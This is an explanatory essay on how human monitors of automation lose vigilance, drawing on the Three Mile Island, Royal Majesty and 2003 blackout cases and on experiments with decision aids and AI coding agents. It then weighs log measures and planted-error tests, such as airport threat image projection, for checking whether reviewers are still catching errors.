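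Emergency pumps started automatically. They would have prevented damage to the reactor core even with the valve open, but the operators feared that the system was filling completely with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods, and the fuel was badly damaged.

The operators overlooked other signs that the valve was open, but more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed the alarms ran more than two hours late. The operators were active and attentive, but they had a wrong idea of what was happening, and the valve light supported it.

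An earlier incident also suggests that equipment and training were more likely causes than carelessness, because a different crew made the same mistake. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. Little harm resulted because the plant was running at only 9% of its power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

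### The Royal Majesty: a map that stayed on course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the error to an antenna cable that came loose within an hour of departure.

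Without the antenna, the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and began to show "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark. They assumed that a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, while the receiver's makers assumed that other equipment would check whether the data were valid. The map on the main console therefore continued to show the ship on its planned route.

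To catch bad position data, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both estimates used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm could not detect the failure.

The officers' own routine had a similar flaw. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart would always agree with the map. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, had the correct position. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with the GPS position being at least 15 miles off when the ship grounded that evening, and the NTSB concluded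 that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

The system's design explains most, but not all, of what went wrong on the first day. The officers knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant. If they plotted every hour, as the master required, they must have read coordinates from the small screen about thirty times without noticing the letters beside them. The receiver had worked well for years, and earlier losses of signal had usually set off the loud alarm as well. The officers had come to wait for the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and no longer watched the receiver itself. The aviation researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had warned of this in 1980, and the NTSB uses their term, *primary/backup inversion*.

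In the last hours, there were many more signs that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported red lights high above the water, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing about them.

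The second officer's false report to the master was a serious failure, and no fault in the display excuses it. But his explanation shows how the map had changed the way he weighed evidence. When the buoy did not appear, he doubted his radar before he doubted the map. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation among the probable causes, along with the cruise line's poor training and the design of the bridge system.

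The depth alarm was also silent, because it was still set to 0 metres, the setting the crew used in port to stop it from sounding continuously. It was normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, which might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that had stopped

On 14 August 2003, a power cut spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and affected about 50 million people. It began in the part of the Ohio grid run by the company FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the company's alarm software stalled soon after 2:14 p.m. while processing an alarm. Operators received no alarms after that, and nothing on their consoles showed that the software had failed.

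Most of the control system kept collecting accurate data, at least at first. If the operators had known the alarms had stopped working, they could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly. Instead, they assumed that no alarms meant no problems. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and each shutdown put more load on the remaining lines.

The server that ran the alarm software failed at 2:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last values they had received. There is no indication that anyone noticed. Automatic pages had alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08. The alarm software was still frozen, but diagnostic checks showed every process running, so the staff believed they had solved the problem. They hadn't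 told the operators about the failure, and they didn't ask whether alarms were coming in again. They first heard about the missing alarms from an operator at 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last valid alarm.

Other people kept phoning the operators with better information. A neighbouring company, AEP, called at 2:32 to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly shut down. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Callers from a nuclear plant and the regional grid coordinators also described signs of trouble. Like the officers on the *Royal Majesty*, the operators judged sound evidence against a display that had failed.

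*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that set the industry's reliability standards, does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because it attributes causes to what people and organisations did or failed to do. That is a sensible reason not to blame a computer or a tree, but it doesn't show that the operators were inattentive. They can fairly be criticised for not following up the telephone calls, but watching the alarm screen more closely would not have helped, because there was nothing on it to see. The system was badly designed, since it gave no warning that the alarm software had stopped, and the way the company worked was also at fault, since the computer staff did not tell the operators.

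### Are missed alerts worse than false ones?

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should make people slower to act on alerts, while missed faults should make them less willing to trust silence, so they spend more time checking for themselves. In 2006 Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in two experiments in which 32 and 24 people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automated aid. The results broadly matched the prediction. People handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse at their other tasks when it missed failures, presumably because they were watching the gauges themselves.

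In a 2007 follow-up by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, thirty-two students did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. One explanation is that false alarms are conspicuous, so they lower people's opinion of the whole aid.

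These experiments do not show that a missed alert is the safer kind of error in a real control room. Participants encountered misses often enough to learn that silence was unreliable, so they protected themselves by checking. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had no such experience. Where faults are rare, a monitor that misses one in a hundred may run for years before an operator finds out that its green light can be wrong. The experiments measured the drawbacks of distrusting silence, whereas a display that always shows green leads operators to trust silence too much.

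Few experiments have directly tested whether people habituate to a dashboard that always looks normal. The brain-scan studies of habituation used warnings, which people had to look at and rate. Parasuraman's flight simulation, which had a misleading green "OK" light, came closer, but every participant had the same light. The experiment therefore can't show whether the light made them less watchful or they would have neglected the gauges anyway. A direct test would give some operators a green light, others a blank panel and others a moving reading, and then stop the monitor without warning. The claim that constant green dulls attention is plausible, but until someone runs such a test on a reasonable scale, it rests mostly on accidents and research into other kinds of display.

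### The case for quiet displays

If nobody learns much from a wall of green lights, designers could remove them and show only exceptions. Airbus cockpits follow a version of this principle, often called the *dark cockpit*. In normal flight the lights on the overhead panel are off, so a light that comes on is easier to notice than one that changes among a hundred green lamps. The operator also has less to habituate to. Some automatic selection is unavoidable anyway, since nobody can follow everything that happens on a power grid at once.

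The drawback is that a dark lamp is even more ambiguous than a green one. It may mean that all is well, that the bulb has burnt out, that the panel has lost power or that the monitor has stopped. A display that shows only exceptions also makes the operator completely dependent on the detector's ability to recognise one. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* put themselves in this position by waiting for the loud alarm, and FirstEnergy's control room was quiet in 2003 because its alarm system had failed.

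A display that stays quiet while the process is normal therefore still has to show that the display itself is working. The usual solution is a *heartbeat*, a signal that a working monitor must keep sending, so that an alarm sounds if the signal stops. This would catch many monitor crashes, and showing the age of each reading would expose stale data. Neither would have helped on the *Royal Majesty*, where new positions kept arriving but were wrong. The officers needed a main console that showed where the positions came from and an automatic comparison with Loran-C. The NTSB recommended such comparisons between independent receivers, and alarms that continue until someone silences them. At Three Mile Island, a sensor on the valve itself would have been more useful than any signal about the state of the control system.

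Even a heartbeat signal can be misleading if it comes from the wrong part of the system. FirstEnergy's diagnostics correctly showed that the alarm program was running, but it was no longer producing alarms. A better check would introduce a harmless test fault at the sensor every few minutes and confirm that an alarm reaches the operator's screen. Software could check the result and notify the operator only if the test failed.

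## Can review activity reveal that oversight is weakening?

An operator can monitor a green light properly without touching anything, but a reviewer has to respond to every item. Before she approves a payment, a diagnosis or a piece of code, she may open a file, ask a question or change something, and review software can easily record all of this. If she does these things less often, she may have stopped checking properly, but she may also have learned which checks matter, or the system may be making fewer errors.

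### What the logs record

The *review interaction rate* is how often a reviewer opens details, requests evidence, edits or otherwise acts on a review screen. Employers can break it down into several measures and consider dwell time alongside them, but each can fall for a harmless reason.

| Measure | What the log records | A harmless reason for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Details opened per item | Files, readings or panels opened, divided by items reviewed | The reviewer has learned which details matter |
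| Share of needed evidence consulted | Needed pieces of evidence opened, divided by all the needed pieces | She got the same facts from a colleague or another screen |
| Dwell time | Time from an item's appearance to the reviewer's response | Practice has made her faster, or the items are simpler |
| Rejection rate | Outputs refused or changed, divided by outputs reviewed | The system makes fewer errors |
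| Requests for information | Questions asked, divided by items reviewed | The outputs now include the answers |

Review activity can hold steady per hour while falling per item. A reviewer who opens 60 details an hour while handling 20 items opens three per item. If she later handles 40 items an hour and still opens 60 details, she opens 1.5 per item.

A count of details also treats every detail as equally useful. Suppose an aid at the waterworks diagnoses a faulty chlorine probe, and three readings are enough to check the diagnosis. An operator who used to open six readings, including those three, and now opens only those three has halved her activity but still sees all the evidence she needs. If she still opens six but replaces the flow meter with an irrelevant reading, her activity is unchanged, but she misses the evidence that the pump is failing. Only the share of needed evidence she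 opens distinguishes these cases, and calculating it requires someone to decide in advance what evidence each decision needs.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose tracking several of these measures for people who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They say reviewers' attention may be waning if review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviews take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also treat a falling rejection rate as a possible sign that reviewers are giving in to the agent. They propose one new measure, which is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

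These proposals improve on raw counts because they compare activity with what the work requires. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on every request, whether the agent wants to correct a typing error or delete a database, would stand out even if her average never changed. But the proposals come from a position paper that does not test whether any of these signs predicts missed errors. For the rejection rate, Mitchell and colleagues cite the study by Ancker's group, in which clinicians with heavier workloads dismissed more of the computer's reminders. With AI agents, they expect tired reviewers to reject less. Both could be true, because dismissing a reminder and approving an agent's action are each the quickest way to get back to work. The clinical evidence therefore can't simply be applied to the review of AI agents.

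### Experiments that logged every check

Moray and Inagaki objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without knowing how much the operator should have checked. A research group in Berlin met this objection by designing a task with a known right amount of checking. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis, usually two to four, so they could use the mouse clicks to measure what share of them each participant had opened.

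Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced this method in 2008. About a fifth of their participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the people who made this mistake had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and that only a minority of those who had checked everything necessary made it. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. These results support using logs, because people who opened less of the needed evidence were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

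Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of such failures again with 88 engineering students. All eventually received a wrong diagnosis, some after five correct ones and others after 20. Half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Two of these 44 students accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

In the study's longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0%. This gap lasted throughout, even though the first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered. The time students took before ordering a repair did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring dwell time alone would not have revealed the difference in checking.

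The link between that share and the errors is weaker than the totals suggest. Most of the difference in errors came from the shorter sessions, where six students without an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis and no students with one did. In the longer sessions, where the researchers had compared checking, three students without an early failure and two with one accepted it. With 22 students in each group, the sample is too small to show whether the extra checks still helped after 20 correct diagnoses. Even if they did, a log showing that staff open 92% of the evidence they need would alarm few managers.

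A related experiment suggests that different kinds of check need separate logs. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a similar simulation. During training, some experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while others were only told that this could happen. Those who experienced the silent faults later monitored the alarm system more closely and missed fewer faults. But they were no better at verifying the aid's diagnoses, and no less likely to follow a wrong one. Three-quarters of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis. A log that combined alarm monitoring with diagnosis checks could have shown an improvement even though the verification of diagnoses had not improved.

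### Opening the evidence without taking it in

The other experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how logs can mislead in both directions. Forty-two engineering students used one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. The researchers warned the aided students to check its diagnoses because it was not perfect. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute periods before getting one wrong.

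During those periods, students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful for checking a diagnosis. But they skipped only unnecessary readings, and still opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary ones. Anyone who counted all their activity would have wrongly concluded that the students were checking less carefully, when they were becoming more efficient.

When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using it accepted the diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The log of necessary checks, in principle the best of these measures, would therefore have looked normal for most of the students who made the mistake.

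People who check all the necessary information and still accept a wrong diagnosis may have noticed the contradiction and believed the aid anyway, or they may not have noticed it. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and five of them had opened everything needed to check it. Only one of the five could correctly report the contradictory readings. Three said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

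Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Students kept up the routine they had learned in training but stopped paying attention to what it showed. The recall test supports this explanation, but the evidence comes from five people, some of whom may have seen the right value and then misremembered it. Across both experiments, 29 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the evidence they needed. A supervisor looking for incomplete checks would have missed those 16.

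Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) found a similar pattern in people who searched for defects on circuit boards. The participants were 42 students in Germany, according to The Psychologist. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot marked the defects it found and was quite reliable, but it missed five. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects (84%), and those working after the robot found 3.3 (66%).

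The students' search behaviour did not reveal this difference. Both groups inspected almost the entire board surface, took their time and rated their effort as high, according to the paper's summary in Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot kept moving over the boards but put less mental effort into the search. They call this *social loafing*, the tendency to try less hard in a team than alone.

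The study did not measure mental effort directly, and part of the result could also be explained by how few unmarked defects were left once the robot had marked most of them. People miss rare targets more often even when they are trying. Whatever the cause, the amount of searching did not reveal the lower catch rate. SciTechDaily reports two limits of the experiment. The students never worked directly with the robot, and they knew the researchers were watching them, which may have made them try harder than they would at work.

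Cars present the same problem. Some driver-assistance systems check whether drivers are attentive by measuring the turning force, or torque, they apply to the steering wheel. After a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the US National Transportation Safety Board judged torque a poor proxy for attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

### Programmers and silent defects

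In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether many kinds of activity were related to people catching an AI agent's mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of answering "yes" or "no" or telling it to fix something. Interviewees also mentioned writing shorter prompts when paying less attention, but a short prompt can also be a good description of a simple task.

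In the main study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks in Python with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed an automatic test, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, its code contained a *silent defect*, a mistake that the test did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

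Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and rose with Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants could not tell when they had failed. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

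In 65 of the 71 cases, they had also done some checking beyond the compulsory test, such as trying an example of their own or asking the agent to check its work. But these checks were often irrelevant to the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should return to zero.

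Participants did the tasks in two rounds and saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects in each round.

| What participants did | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the compulsory test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
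| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

The share of defects fixed almost doubled, while the share of cases with some extra checking stayed the same. A log that recorded only whether people had checked would have shown no improvement. The study can't show what caused the improvement, because everyone saw their results and had more practice by the second round.

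In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but they did not always correct it. In five of these cases they did not recognise what the evidence meant, like the students who opened the right readings in the life-support simulation. In another four they recognised the defect but failed to correct it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also compared 21 measures of keyboard and cursor activity. People typed and moved the cursor at similar rates whether they fixed a defect or missed it. But when they fixed one, they had spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They were probably reading the code or thinking about it during these pauses, though they may have spent some of that time waiting for the agent. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished success from failure.

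Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Comparing ratings between people revealed little about who had actually checked more. Participants gave these ratings after each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel that they had been thorough.

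A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they are weak evidence of how quickly care fades.

Reviewers probably did better in this study than they would in normal work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four tasks out of six, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than people whose agent is usually right. However, nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

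### Does dwell time measure scrutiny?

Time was the clearest difference between success and failure in *Looks Fine to Me*. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time came from correcting the defect and testing the correction, so the difference does not establish that five more minutes would have led the others to succeed.

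The life-support experiments have the same complication. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than those who accepted it, but the two groups had not differed during the 18 correct diagnoses beforehand. The successful students slowed down when something did not fit. Students' speed on ordinary faults did not predict which of them would notice the wrong diagnosis.

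Average dwell time is a poor measure of oversight where errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each spend 60 seconds on every correct item. The first notices faulty items and spends 120 seconds on each, while the second misses them and spends 60. If ten items in 1,000 are faulty, the first reviewer averages 60.6 seconds and the second 60.0. The first reviewer's average would fall below the second's if they became just one second faster on correct items.

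Shorter reviews can also be harmless. The English breast-screening readers sped up with no measurable loss in detection.

The evidence of harm is better when an organisation cuts the time available. In 2017, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman published a study of US patent examiners, who get less time for each application as they rise in rank. After these promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more patents. The patent office set the time limits, so the result is less likely to reflect examiners choosing to hurry through applications they already considered sound. A promotion may also change other parts of the job, but the study is a reason to take a fall in dwell time seriously when it follows a cut in staff or a higher quota.

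Dwell time is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short for the reviewer to have read the material. Someone who approves a 20-page contract five seconds after it appears has not read it, unless she had already seen it elsewhere. A long dwell time is much weaker evidence that she read it, since the contract may have stayed on her screen while she was on the phone.

Even this use works only if reviewers don't adapt to it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If staff know that approvals under 30 seconds attract attention, they can wait 30 seconds before clicking, and they have a strong reason to if their employer also uses the logs to judge their performance.

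### Two explanations for the same fall in rejections

The rejection rate seems closer to what an employer wants to know, because it records what the reviewer decided. But it depends on the system as well as on her:

rejections = errors × catch rate + sound items × rate of needless rejection

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 items a month and never rejects a sound one. Her monthly rejections fall from 30 to 10. A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could happen because fewer items were faulty or because she caught a smaller share of the faulty ones.

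| Situation | Errors among 1,000 items | Catch rate | Rejections | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 |
| Later, if the system has improved | 13 | 75% | 10 | 3 |
| Later, if the reviewer catches less | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |

In both of the later situations, the log contains ten rejections and 990 approvals. If the system has improved, about three errors are getting through, fewer than before, but if the reviewer is catching less, 30 are getting through, three times as many as before. An employer who guesses wrong may pester a careful reviewer, or give the system more freedom just as more of its errors are getting through.

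Rejections can fall because the reviewer makes fewer needless ones. If she had at first been rejecting 10 faulty items and 20 sound ones, and has since learned to accept the sound ones, her rejections would also fall from 30 to 10. She would catch as many errors as before, and her colleagues would have 20 fewer needless queries to deal with. Something like this seems to have happened among the breast-screening readers, who recalled fewer healthy women as they went on.

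Adding the other measures to the log may not resolve the question. If dwell time and the number of details opened have also fallen, the reviewer may have stopped paying attention, or may have noticed that the system makes fewer errors and sensibly chosen to spend less time on it. Several falling measures are therefore weaker evidence of inattention than they seem, because the same improvement in the system could explain them all.

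Comparing reviewers can help if the employer assigns items to them at random. If everyone's rejections fall in the week after a software update, the update is a likely cause. If one person's rejections fall gradually while her colleagues' do not, the system has probably not changed, though she may be making fewer needless rejections rather than becoming less careful. The comparison fails if all the reviewers are growing less careful together, as they might after months with a reliable system.

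The surest way to tell the explanations apart is to find out how many errors are getting through. The employer could have a second person examine 100 of the 990 approved items, chosen at random, without showing her the first reviewer's decisions. Assuming she recognises every error she sees, she has about a 96% chance of finding at least one if 30 got through, but only about a 27% chance if three did. In practice she will miss some, and she may well miss the same ones as the first reviewer if they are hard to see.

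This works much less well when errors are rare. If only one item in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who catches 75% of errors will reject nothing in 47% of months. If her catch rate drops to 25%, she will reject nothing in 78% of months. A month without rejections is therefore common for both good and poor reviewers, and rechecking 100 approved items would almost always find no errors. Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer knows how many there were to catch.

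## How can planted errors measure whether reviewers are still looking?

A *planted error* is a known fault that an employer inserts into the work stream to see whether the reviewer catches it. The reviewer whose monthly rejections fell from 30 to 10 may still catch 75% of errors, or her catch rate may have dropped to 25%. If her employer plants 50 errors, she will find about 38 in the first case and only 12 or 13 in the second. The employer can tell these cases apart without knowing how many errors the system is making.

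The planted faults should resemble those the system makes. A firm that reviews automated payments could copy past mistakes, such as a duplicated invoice or a wrong account number, into new items. Past mistakes are a biased sample, though, because the firm knows only about those that somebody found. The firm then adds the faulty items to the normal queue at random times. Reviewers may know that such tests happen, but not which items are tests.

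The software records each response, and it has to reveal that the fault was planted before any harm follows. If the reviewer approves a planted payment, the software must stop it before money leaves the account. Catching a fault can also do harm. An operator who notices a planted drop in the chlorine reading might add chlorine the water doesn't need, so the test has to end as soon as she responds.

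Finally, the employer removes the planted items from the ordinary records. If a reviewer rejects ten real errors and eight planted ones in a month, an uncorrected log will contain 18 rejections, and the system will look nearly twice as faulty as it is.

In 2026, researchers used this method on people supervising an AI agent by replacing one approval prompt with a dangerous command. Airports have used it for much longer.

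### Projected threats at airports

Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately tells her whether she has found a projected one. If she has, she must examine the picture again without the projection, because the bag could also contain a real threat. If there was no projection, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who doesn't respond to a projected image in time gets a message that she missed it.

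At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the checkpoints. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the office that audits federal agencies, TSA managers must check projection scores every month and retrain anyone who scores below a secret target. The TSA also uses the scores to improve the images. It may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and it reviews those that people often miss to see whether they are unrealistically hard.

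These uses depend on complete data. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results in fiscal year 2013. Some had switched projection off for long periods because the software was incompatible with new X-ray machines. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had sent in its results.

### Do the scores predict real detection?

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. To answer this, they measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck.

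About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the average hit rate was below 90%, which is enough to group screeners roughly. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, and reaching that took an average of 214 images. Scores became less informative over time because more screeners caught nearly everything. In the last six months, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that.

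The researchers also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. When a screener's projection score was one standard deviation higher, her odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. Screeners found 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or periods, but a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. This evidence comes from a single airport, and an earlier study found a link between projection scores and covert test results in one dataset but not in another.

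Projection is also meant to improve detection by making threats less rare, as Wolfe's bursts of common targets did in the laboratory. But the airport in Buser's study aimed to project threats onto only 2.9% of bags, so threats were still rare and the laboratory result may not carry over. The study doesn't test whether projection improves detection, because it has no comparison group working without it. An airport could test this by switching projection off in randomly chosen lanes and comparing covert test results between lanes with and without it.

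### Covert tests by inspectors

A covert test can examine the whole checkpoint, including body searches and hand searches of bags, whereas projection tests only how well screeners read X-ray images. The best-known results leaked in June 2015. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security teams had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Officials confirmed the figure, according to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). The testers had no specialised background or training, as Zenko notes in *How Not to Red Team*. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the result had not surprised the TSA, whose own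 tests had shown similar failures.

Seventy tests are enough to rule out bad luck, since the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 88% to 99%. But the 96% failure rate doesn't measure only how often screeners overlooked weapons in X-ray pictures, because, as GAO points out, the testers were also probing the equipment and the procedures. Even an attentive screener will let through an object that the scanner can't detect. The failure rate also depends on the hiding places the testers chose, which may partly explain why the European screeners did so much better. The TSA responded with an eight-hour course that taught screeners about the limits of the equipment as well as the threats.

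The government has published little since then that would show whether detection has improved. DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures after another round of tests, but classified the details. An anonymous source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that the failure rate in those tests was more than half, and that 80% was "in the ballpark". In 2019, HSToday reported that auditors who had observed 26 covert tests found the TSA had become better at running them, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent classified audit that raised serious concerns about screening and then stalled inside the department.

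Covert tests are also hard to keep secret. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports as local staff had been running. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed covert. One small airport struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. Defense Daily reported in 2009 that an internal TSA message had described the inspector general's testers and their methods. A high catch rate may therefore mean only that staff knew a test was coming.

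### How many planted errors are enough?

If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so she could be missing anywhere from one error in nine to one in three.

It takes even more planted errors to detect a change. The number needed in each of two periods is roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

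where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the catch rates before and after. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (known as 80% *power*). For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 planted errors before and 80 after. The last column of the table assumes that a reviewer handles 1,000 items a month and that ten of them are planted.

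| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted errors needed in each period | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 4 months |
| 60% | 80 | 8 months |
| 70% | 290 | 2.4 years |
| 75% | 1,090 | 9 years |

A small team can seldom track one reviewer's performance from month to month. Eight reviewers together would provide 80 results a month, enough to detect a fall in the team's average from 80% to 60%. But if one reviewer dropped from 80% to 20% while the others stayed the same, the average would fall only to 72.5%, and detecting that reliably would take about 500 planted errors per period.

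A drop that severe is easier to see in the reviewer's own results. Someone who normally catches 80% of planted errors has less than a 1% chance of catching four or fewer out of ten, while someone who has dropped to 20% will do so 97% of the time. With eight careful reviewers tested every month, flagging everyone who scores that low would still flag one of them by mistake about once every 20 months.

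Airports have more data, but monthly scores are still imprecise. Screeners in Buser's study saw an average of 345 projected images in six months, or about 58 a month. With 58 images, a screener whose true catch rate is 80% could easily score from 70% to 90% in a given month. If American screeners see similar numbers, the TSA will send some people to retraining because they missed its monthly target through bad luck.

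### Are planted errors a fair test?

Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. Of these, 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in plain view on a tray, where a smuggler would be unlikely to put it.

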